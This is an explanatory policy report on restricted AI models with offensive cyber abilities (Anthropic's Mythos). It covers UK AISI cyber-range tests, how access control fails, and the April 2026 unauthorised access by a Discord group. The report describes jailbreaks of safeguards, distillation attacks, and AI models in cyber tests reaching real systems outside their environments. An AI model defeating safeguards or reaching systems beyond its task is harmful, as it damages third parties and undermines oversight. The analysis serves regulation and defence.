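# Government oversight of AI models with offensive cyber capabilities, and what unauthorised access to one means for regulation

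## What is a restricted AI model, and how can control over it be lost?

A restricted AI model is one that only approved organisations or people may use, because of the harm others could do with it. The best-known examples are the Claude Mythos models, the first of which the American AI company Anthropic introduced in April 2026. They are general-purpose systems, good at tasks such as programming and scientific work, but Anthropic restricts them chiefly for their offensive cyber capability, the ability to find flaws in computer systems and turn them into working attacks. Its competitor OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before letting them use its models for such work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Governments have also begun to intervene. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch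 off two of its models temporarily.

### Weights, interfaces and software flaws

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. To train one, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, changing them slightly at each step until the network's answers become useful. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer.

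Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. In a study on protecting weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures are old, but the gap between them is why weights are worth stealing.

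Most customers never have access to the weights. The developer keeps them on its own servers or on those of a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. The customer's software sends requests over the internet through an interface (an API), using a key that works much like a password, and the servers run the model and send back the answer. Because every request passes through these servers, the developer can check whose account it comes from, filter it, record it, and close the account. The developer of an open-weight model loses all of these controls because it publishes the weights for anyone to download.

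These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are mistakes in a program that let someone make it do things its makers never meant to allow, such as handing over data or control of the machine. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. When the makers learn of a vulnerability, they can issue a corrected version, called a patch, which protects everyone who installs it. A zero-day vulnerability is one the makers do not yet know about, so it has no patch. Such flaws can go unnoticed for decades. Mythos Preview found one that was 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The same search can help a defender fix a flaw or an attacker exploit it, depending on who learns of it first, which is why a developer might care so much about who does the searching.

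### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The company expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely. It therefore gave the model first to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could find and fix its flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, a shorter page on the scheme, describes this as a "head start" for defenders.

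The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, four large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft), the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Fortune (2026) put their number at roughly 40 on launch day, and Anthropic put it at "over 40". Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, whose software is free for anyone to use and often depends on volunteers.

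Anthropic quickly widened access to the model. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the first 50 or so, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If that is right, restricting access to such a model becomes less useful every month, and a leak in the first weeks does more harm than the same leak a year later.

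The British defence think tank RUSI traces the practice of holding back AI models to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages out of concern about disinformation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the 2026 schemes as consolidating that practice, but objects that each company still sets its own tiers, with no shared standard and no obvious recourse for those it leaves out.

### Mythos and Fable

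Press reports often run the different models together. Anthropic released four generations in 2026, and from June onwards each came in two forms.

| Date (2026) | Restricted form | Public form |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

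Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request as touching on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Later pairs work the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes "two configurations" of a single model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeats the point for the November versions. Since June, therefore, the restriction has applied to how the model is served, because the public and restricted forms have the same weights.

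Anthropic changed course abruptly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. In fact, as late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release needed safeguards which it, and as far as it knew every other developer, had "yet to develop". On 9 June it called its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and described months of work on them. Perhaps the last test results arrived that week, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

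The difference between the public and restricted forms also changes over time. Anthropic loosened the filters with version 5.1 after developers complained, and some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a three-tier scheme through which security professionals have also been able to apply for restricted access since 6 October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply for it with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to test them, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and flight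 systems, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for this tier. All three tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. The term "restricted" therefore covers much broader access in November than it did in April, when about 50 organisations had the model.

Customers can also use Mythos without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes arrangements in which a security product runs the model in the background and gives the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot type in a request for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, and the reasoning seems sound as long as the product confines the model to its task.

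Three government bodies matter most. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the same department, tests AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government.

### How control fails

Control over access to an AI model is lost when the limits on who can use it, or on what they can obtain from it, fail. In writing on AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers instead to humans no longer being able to direct the model itself. The limits on access can fail in several ways, and how much a developer or a government can do afterwards varies greatly between them.

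Theft of the weights is the worst way to lose control of a model. The thief can run the model on rented or stolen computers, without limits or monitoring. The classifiers between Fable and its users are separate systems, so a thief who copied only the weights would not have to get past them. Some tendency to refuse to help with attacks may be built into the weights, but further training can remove it, a problem that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes for models whose developers publish their weights. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights and thinks an attacker might work it out from them.

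No one can revoke a stolen copy of a model's weights. A court may punish the thief, but the file will still exist, probably in several places by then. The theft is easiest to notice during the copying, because a frontier model's weights run to terabytes and a transfer that large should stand out on a well-monitored network. Afterwards the developer can't see how the copy is used, because the thief's requests never reach its servers. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years. It also counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

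Unapproved use through the interface is a smaller loss of control, because the intruders can send requests and read the answers but do not hold the model. This happened to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, when a small group got in through the environment of one of Anthropic's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The developer can close the route once it finds it, but it cannot take back what the intruders have already saved, and a working exploit for an unpatched flaw remains just as useful after the account closes. Even a developer that can record every request may miss the intrusion, because an intruder using a customer's key looks like that customer. If the intruder gets in through a contractor or a cloud provider, that company may be better placed than the developer to notice unusual activity.

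An approved user can also misuse the model without breaking in. A dishonest employee of a testing firm, for example, has all the access that the firm's tier allows. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, bans uses such as extortion in every tier, and requires organisations in the two higher tiers to run background checks. But a request to break into a bank's system looks much the same whether or not the bank has agreed to the test, and the developer knows less about that agreement than the employer and the bank do. Anthropic's main tool against such misuse is its record of requests, which it keeps for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt from this retention. Attackers have already misused ordinary commercial models in this way. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a model anyone could buy to automate most of an operation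 against about thirty targets in late 2025.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. Jailbreaks are particularly important for Fable and Mythos because anyone who fully defeats Fable's cyber safeguards has, for practical purposes, Mythos. That access lasts only until the developer closes their account. The developer can also retrain the classifier, but until it does, the jailbreak works for everyone who has read about it. Anthropic concedes that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims instead to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. Its outside testers found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws), although UK AISI made progress towards one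 in a short trial. Such testers are one likely source of warning. Stored requests are another, and they matter because the classifier will, by definition, have let a successful jailbreak through.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. Developers do it legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. An outsider who does it ends up with the weights of a new model, usually weaker than the original. Closing the outsider's accounts stops further copying but doesn't remove the copy, so distillation falls between a breach of the interface and theft of the weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account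 on average, which helps explain why such a campaign is hard to detect by looking at one customer at a time. The developer is still the most likely to notice, since only it can compare traffic across all accounts. The campaigns became public in February, before Mythos Preview was available to anyone outside its early group of testers.

A model may also act beyond its instructions, for instance by accessing a computer its user never told it to touch. This differs from a loss of control over access because it can happen without any outsider gaining anything. The user can stop the run and the developer can withdraw the model, but neither step undoes damage to someone else's system. The person supervising the task may notice first, or the owner of the computer may. Vetting customers helps little when the customer has done nothing wrong, so the relevant evidence is about the model's own behaviour.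 For Mythos 5, the June announcement reported Anthropic's own automated assessment, which found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8.

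## How dangerous are the cyber abilities of these models?

How much a leaked model matters depends on what it can do for whoever obtains it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the public had only the company's own claims about what the model could do. UK AISI tested it within the month. Those tests are probably the best public evidence, because the institute gives the same tests to models from different developers.

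### UK AISI's tests in spring 2026

UK AISI tests models in two ways. In the first, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text in a small, self-contained exercise. These tasks come in four grades, and the expert grade typically requires ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

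The second kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full takeover, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, gets instructions to attack it, and may use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would do against the industrial part.

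This was a large change in a short time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models available at the end of January and found that they consistently failed tasks that needed long planning and rarely recovered from their own mistakes.

Anthropic's lead over its competitors was brief. On 30 April UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished the same 32-step range in 2 of 10 attempts. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites the accompanying scores on expert tasks as 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. The two published figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than this gap of 2.8 percentage points, so it would be unwise to rank the models.

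In May UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not renamed the model, so a regulator relying on the April result would have had outdated information within weeks.

UK AISI also tracks how long a task the models can handle. It estimates how long each of its small tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes. In February the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. It is hard to tell how far above, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.

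### The strongest models of autumn 2026

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberate trail of weaknesses for the model to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's defences. The models received only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

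On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

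| Published (2026) | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
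| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, unveiled in September, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The newer model's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. UK AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other developers' models.

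Real products are harder to attack than a simulated company. The testing firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes several zero-day vulnerabilities that the model found, including one in a widely used database system that let the model run its own code on the server. Another was in a common browser, but the testers had switched off a layer of protection that ordinary users have. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest grade, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

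That last finding does not fit easily with OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", which Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. UK AISI considers its results consistent with the rating. The explanation may be that "hardened" covers a wide range of systems. Zero Energy follows many good practices, but it is a network built for a test, whereas the makers of the toughest commercial products have had years of real attacks to learn from.

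Developers' own benchmarks have become less useful for judging these abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, the model scored 39 per cent when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. In either case, the lower score is the better guide to what the model could do with a newly disclosed flaw.

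### What the simulations leave out

UK AISI's spring ranges had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real break-in, an alarm can lead defenders to cut off the intruder, work out how the attack was done and close that route, sometimes for everyone who uses the same software. A criminal may also be arrested. An attacker facing these risks has to move slowly and give up some promising routes, but a model in an undefended network does not. For this reason, AISI would not say in April whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

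Zero Energy partly answers this objection, because its machines ran software that looks for signs of an attack and the models succeeded anyway. But it still had no security team and no automated system to respond to an intrusion. The institute had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users, which Zorz notes is unlike most organisations today.

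Some of the omissions may instead have made the test understate the danger. A larger budget, better tools or human guidance could each have improved the model's results. Real companies also tend to have careless staff and forgotten machines on their networks, and Zero Energy had neither.

Probably the most useful evidence on whether these models would be detected comes from Irregular's set of 22 short tasks. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor at finding flaws and attacking networks, but at avoiding detection it scored 52 per cent against 51. This is thin evidence from so few tasks, but it suggests that the models' ability to break in is growing faster than their ability to stay hidden. If so, an organisation that watches its network closely still has an advantage over one that doesn't.

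Nearly all of these figures overstate what an ordinary customer can do with a public model. UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results describe what someone could do with unrestricted access, or after fully defeating the safeguards. That is the right thing to measure for a regulator worried about loss of control over access.

### Who gains from access

Riegler and colleagues object that such tests credit the model with abilities that belong partly to the system around it. That system, often called a scaffold or harness, includes the tools the model can use, the instructions it gets and the programs that check its work.

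Researchers tested a model small enough to run on a laptop, Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B, on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine different flaws. Several copies of the model worked together inside an expert-built set-up, which included a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, a hand-made collection of test inputs and a program that detects crashes. The complete system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the model alone pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine flaws. It met the stricter standard, producing an input that triggers the flaw, for none of them.

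The 9 of 9 result shows that an expert can do a lot without a frontier model, so restricting access to one hinders experts less than one might expect. The 0 of 9 result suggests that a beginner, who has no expert-built system around the model, would get almost nothing from a small one. On this evidence, unauthorised access to a restricted model most helps people who could not have built the rest of the system themselves.

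Riegler and colleagues partly accept this objection to their argument. They reply that governments mainly worry about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who already have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a good set-up once somebody publishes it. Later evidence supports the second point. In November the NCSC reported that attackers were using freely available hacking frameworks together with cheap open-weight models.

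But the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models. The researchers acknowledge that they had refined their set-up over five versions against the same nine flaws. Conventional tools did nearly all the work, and the only flaw credited to the model was one that another part of the system had already found. The researchers also never tried a larger model. UK AISI's Zero Energy results come closer to that comparison. An older model always failed on the same network where a newer one always succeeded, so the model clearly mattered a great deal there.

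Cyber ability can depend on both the model and the set-up around it. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a project that compared different set-ups around a single frontier model and found that success rates on a set of general computing tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In another part of that work, an open-weight model found ten unknown flaws in a real web browser, although this took a cluster of 192 specialised chips running for a week. The model itself may also be starting to matter more. On Zero Energy, the Astra models built and repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A model that can build its own set-up gives a beginner some of what only experts had before, but it is unclear how much, because the institute did not measure how far the models would help a human attacker.

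The same paper also tested jailbreaks in a separate experiment. Five copies of the small model worked together to try to get harmful answers from two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and together made 225 attempts on each. An AI judge counted 60.9 per cent of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40 per cent of those on Claude as successes. One of the researchers then read every answer the judge had counted as a success, looking for instructions that someone could use. By that standard, the success rate was 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o and zero for Claude. The judge had scored many carefully worded refusals as successes.

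Only one person read the answers, and only once, without recording the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published set of criteria ranked the two models the same way, but put Claude at between 2 and 12 per cent. Claude's score of zero is therefore doubtful, though the gap between the models is fairly secure. A regulator can learn little from a reported jailbreak rate until someone has checked what the answers contain.

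### How soon others catch up

When UK AISI published its GPT-5.5 results, OpenAI was already offering the model to the public through ChatGPT and its API, while access to Mythos Preview was still restricted. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but The Decoder reports that UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

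According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics have used this comparison to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is a fair challenge. If a model of about the same ability was on sale from April and no wave of disasters followed, the ability may be less dangerous than it looks, the safeguards and monitoring around GPT-5.5 may have done more than the jailbreak suggests, or attackers may need time to adopt new tools. Epoch AI adds that Mythos 5, June's restricted model, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks.

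Open-weight models take longer to catch up with the frontier, but their safeguards are easy to remove. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 (June 2026), matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the small tasks but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the simulated networks. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker because it uses few networks.

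A gap of 4 to 7 months means that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and early November 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, the same gap gives January to April 2027. These dates are rough. The institute warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat jumps as large as those of April, and it thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models. At the earlier rate of progress, a lag of this size means that the best closed models handle tasks about two to three times as long as the best open-weight models can.

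A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker who can run DeepSeek about seventy times for the price of one Opus run may not need the best model, at least against targets where a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker.

Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, says in CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, "It's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years on this." Even a head start of a few months is worth much less if nobody installs the available fixes.

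### Evidence from real attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally change both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," their statement said.

The first visible effect was a rise in the number of flaws that companies found and fixed. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. The rise is partly good news, since these flaws existed before anyone recorded them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching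 rise in exploitation. Daniel had said much the same in July, when members of his information-sharing group reported attackers working faster and "at a slightly bigger scale", but not the expected surge in attacks.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software designed for authorised security testing, and that one such framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC also said the tools did not let attackers do anything that a typical attacker could not do without them.

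The two November statements are compatible. AI is finding a great many unknown flaws, but so far the attacks the NCSC describes mostly use old ones, against organisations that had not taken basic security measures. This is quite different from the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and closer to the pattern in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without much changing their goals.

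The danger may grow. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The same article reports that during security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These accidents show that the models' abilities work outside simulations. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

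In its November account, the NCSC also names two sources of cheap AI for attackers. One is open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw. The other is illegal resellers of access to commercial models, so some of these attackers already buy access that no developer approved.

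## What happened when outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview?

The best-documented case of outsiders using a restricted model began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Almost everything known about the case comes from that article and a short statement Anthropic gave to reporters.

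### How the group got in

The forum was a private Discord chat channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. They run bots that search unsecured websites for details AI companies have left there, according to the Bloomberg extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

One member of the group had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor and had permission to use them and related software for that work. The group then guessed Mythos Preview's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Some details of that format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers on training.

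The contract worker's permission probably mattered more than the guessed address, because an address is normally useless without valid credentials. That makes the case closer to insider misuse than to a break-in by strangers. Press coverage tended to focus on the guess. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) said the group needed no sophisticated exploits, which is true as far as anyone knows.

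This was the second lapse involving Mythos. Fortune first learned of the model because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

### Confirmed facts and anonymous claims

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence of activity beyond that vendor or of any effect on its own systems. It also confirmed the investigation to the news agency AFP, whose story Daily Sabah published as *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

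The statement contains no admission that anyone gained access, but Bloomberg has good evidence that the group did. Its reporters saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration by the group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) and The Next Web. A live demonstration is fairly hard to fake, but it only shows that the group had access to the model that day, not what the group had done with it over the previous two weeks.

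The only public account of what the group did with the model comes from one person, who asked Bloomberg for anonymity for fear of reprisal. This person said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage, and that it had tried tasks like building simple websites and had made no requests related to cybersecurity. Judging by the extract, the source seems to be the contract worker whose access the group used. If so, the only person vouching for the group is also the one with the most to lose if evidence of misuse emerged.

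All of this may be true. Anthropic is in a good position to find out, since its records might show the requests made from the contractor's account. But it hasn't said publicly whether the records support the story.

The same person claimed that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". Anthropic's statement doesn't address this, and nothing else in the public evidence supports it. This is the more worrying of the two claims because, if it is true, Mythos Preview was only the most famous of the models exposed, and the contract worker's permission covered far more than any one evaluation could have needed.

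Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Jungco noted in April, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, that the full scope of the access was unclear. Neither the vendor's name nor the date the access ended is public. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access to the model when its article appeared, so it lasted at least two weeks.

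Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes security changes, but Anthropic had made them during the previous month in response to different incidents. In three of these later incidents, Claude models undergoing cyber tests got into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment gave them internet access. The April case instead involved people gaining unauthorised access to a model, but the weak point was again a system that an outside company ran for Anthropic.

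### Which control failed

The Next Web argues that the group exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. It calls the case "a vendor security failure as much as a model governance failure". The description is reasonable but leaves open who made the mistake.

If Anthropic had approved the vendor to test Mythos Preview, the vendor or its worker let in people it should have kept out. If Anthropic had approved the vendor only for other models, a system accepted a credential that should not have worked for this one, and the fault is more likely to be Anthropic's. The group had to guess the model's location, which suggests the second explanation, because someone assigned to test Mythos Preview would presumably have known where it was. This evidence is weak, since the vendor may have had approval while this worker was on another project. A regulator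 would want to know which explanation was correct before deciding whether to write rules for vendors or for developers.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". A list of approved organisations is a policy in this sense, because it has no effect on a server that never checks it.

Detection also seems to have failed, since nobody had stopped the group by the time Bloomberg published. It isn't clear when Anthropic first knew. Its statement refers to a report, which suggests but doesn't prove that the company learned of the access from journalists. The group's choice of tasks may help explain the delay. The anonymous source said the members avoided cybersecurity requests to escape Anthropic's notice, and a filter for hacking would not flag a contractor's account for building websites. Checking who was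 using the account, rather than what they typed, might have worked better.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had the model, and Lindner estimated that this meant thousands of people had access. Even that count seems too low, because the Discord group got in through a firm that evaluates models, not through one of the companies using Mythos Preview to fix their software. Such firms and their temporary staff add to the number of people who might let someone in.

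### What the group's restraint tells a regulator

Even if this group did nothing worse than build websites, the next one could be criminals, who would find the same access just as useful. The Next Web points out that good intentions are not a reliable safeguard when the tool can produce working exploits by itself.

The public knows about this group because one member talked to a journalist and others were willing to show off what they had. A ransomware gang would have kept quiet. Intrusions that come to light this way will therefore be less harmful, on average, than those that don't, and a regulator who judged the danger from the known cases would underestimate it. Tech Brew similarly warns that other groups may already have extracted dangerous knowledge from the model.

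The group's restraint is even less reassuring because, according to the source, it avoided cyber requests for fear of getting caught. That kind of caution depends on what a user stands to gain. Hobbyists who want to keep playing with a model for as long as possible have good reason to avoid attention, but someone who needs only one working exploit may not mind losing the account an hour later.

On the day Bloomberg's report appeared, Mozilla said that it had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Outsiders with the same model could have searched the same code for vulnerabilities, perhaps before every user had installed the fixes.

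Lindner went further and told Fortune that if a random forum had got in, then China had too. It is fair to argue that China had the opportunity, because a state intelligence service has more ways to recruit or deceive a contractor than a Discord channel does, but this is not evidence that China got in. Lindner was also unsure how much of the model's supposed danger was marketing.

Restricting a model may attract some people to it. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck compared Anthropic's publicity for Mythos to a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers compete to break into a system and retrieve something hidden there. The comparison fits the Discord group quite well, because its members were collecting unreleased models and Anthropic had just publicised a particularly desirable one.

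Several people had access for two weeks, and no known attack resulted. That is at least consistent with the view that the danger depends on who holds the model and how hard they try. By the end of April anyone could pay for GPT-5.5, which did about as well in UK AISI's tests, so access to a model this capable became less exclusive within weeks.

### Did anyone have to report it?

CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, reportedly had no access to Mythos Preview in April, although the National Security Agency and CAISI did. CISA therefore could not test what the intruders might have been able to do, and it would have had to learn of the intrusion from Anthropic or the press. Several recent laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, and the Mythos case is a good test of them because the facts are simple. Outsiders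 used a restricted model through an interface for at least two weeks. As far as anyone knows, they did not take the weights or hurt anybody.

**California.** SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws discussed here that was in force in April 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which almost certainly includes Mythos Preview. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

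- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", provided that it "results in death or bodily injury"
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
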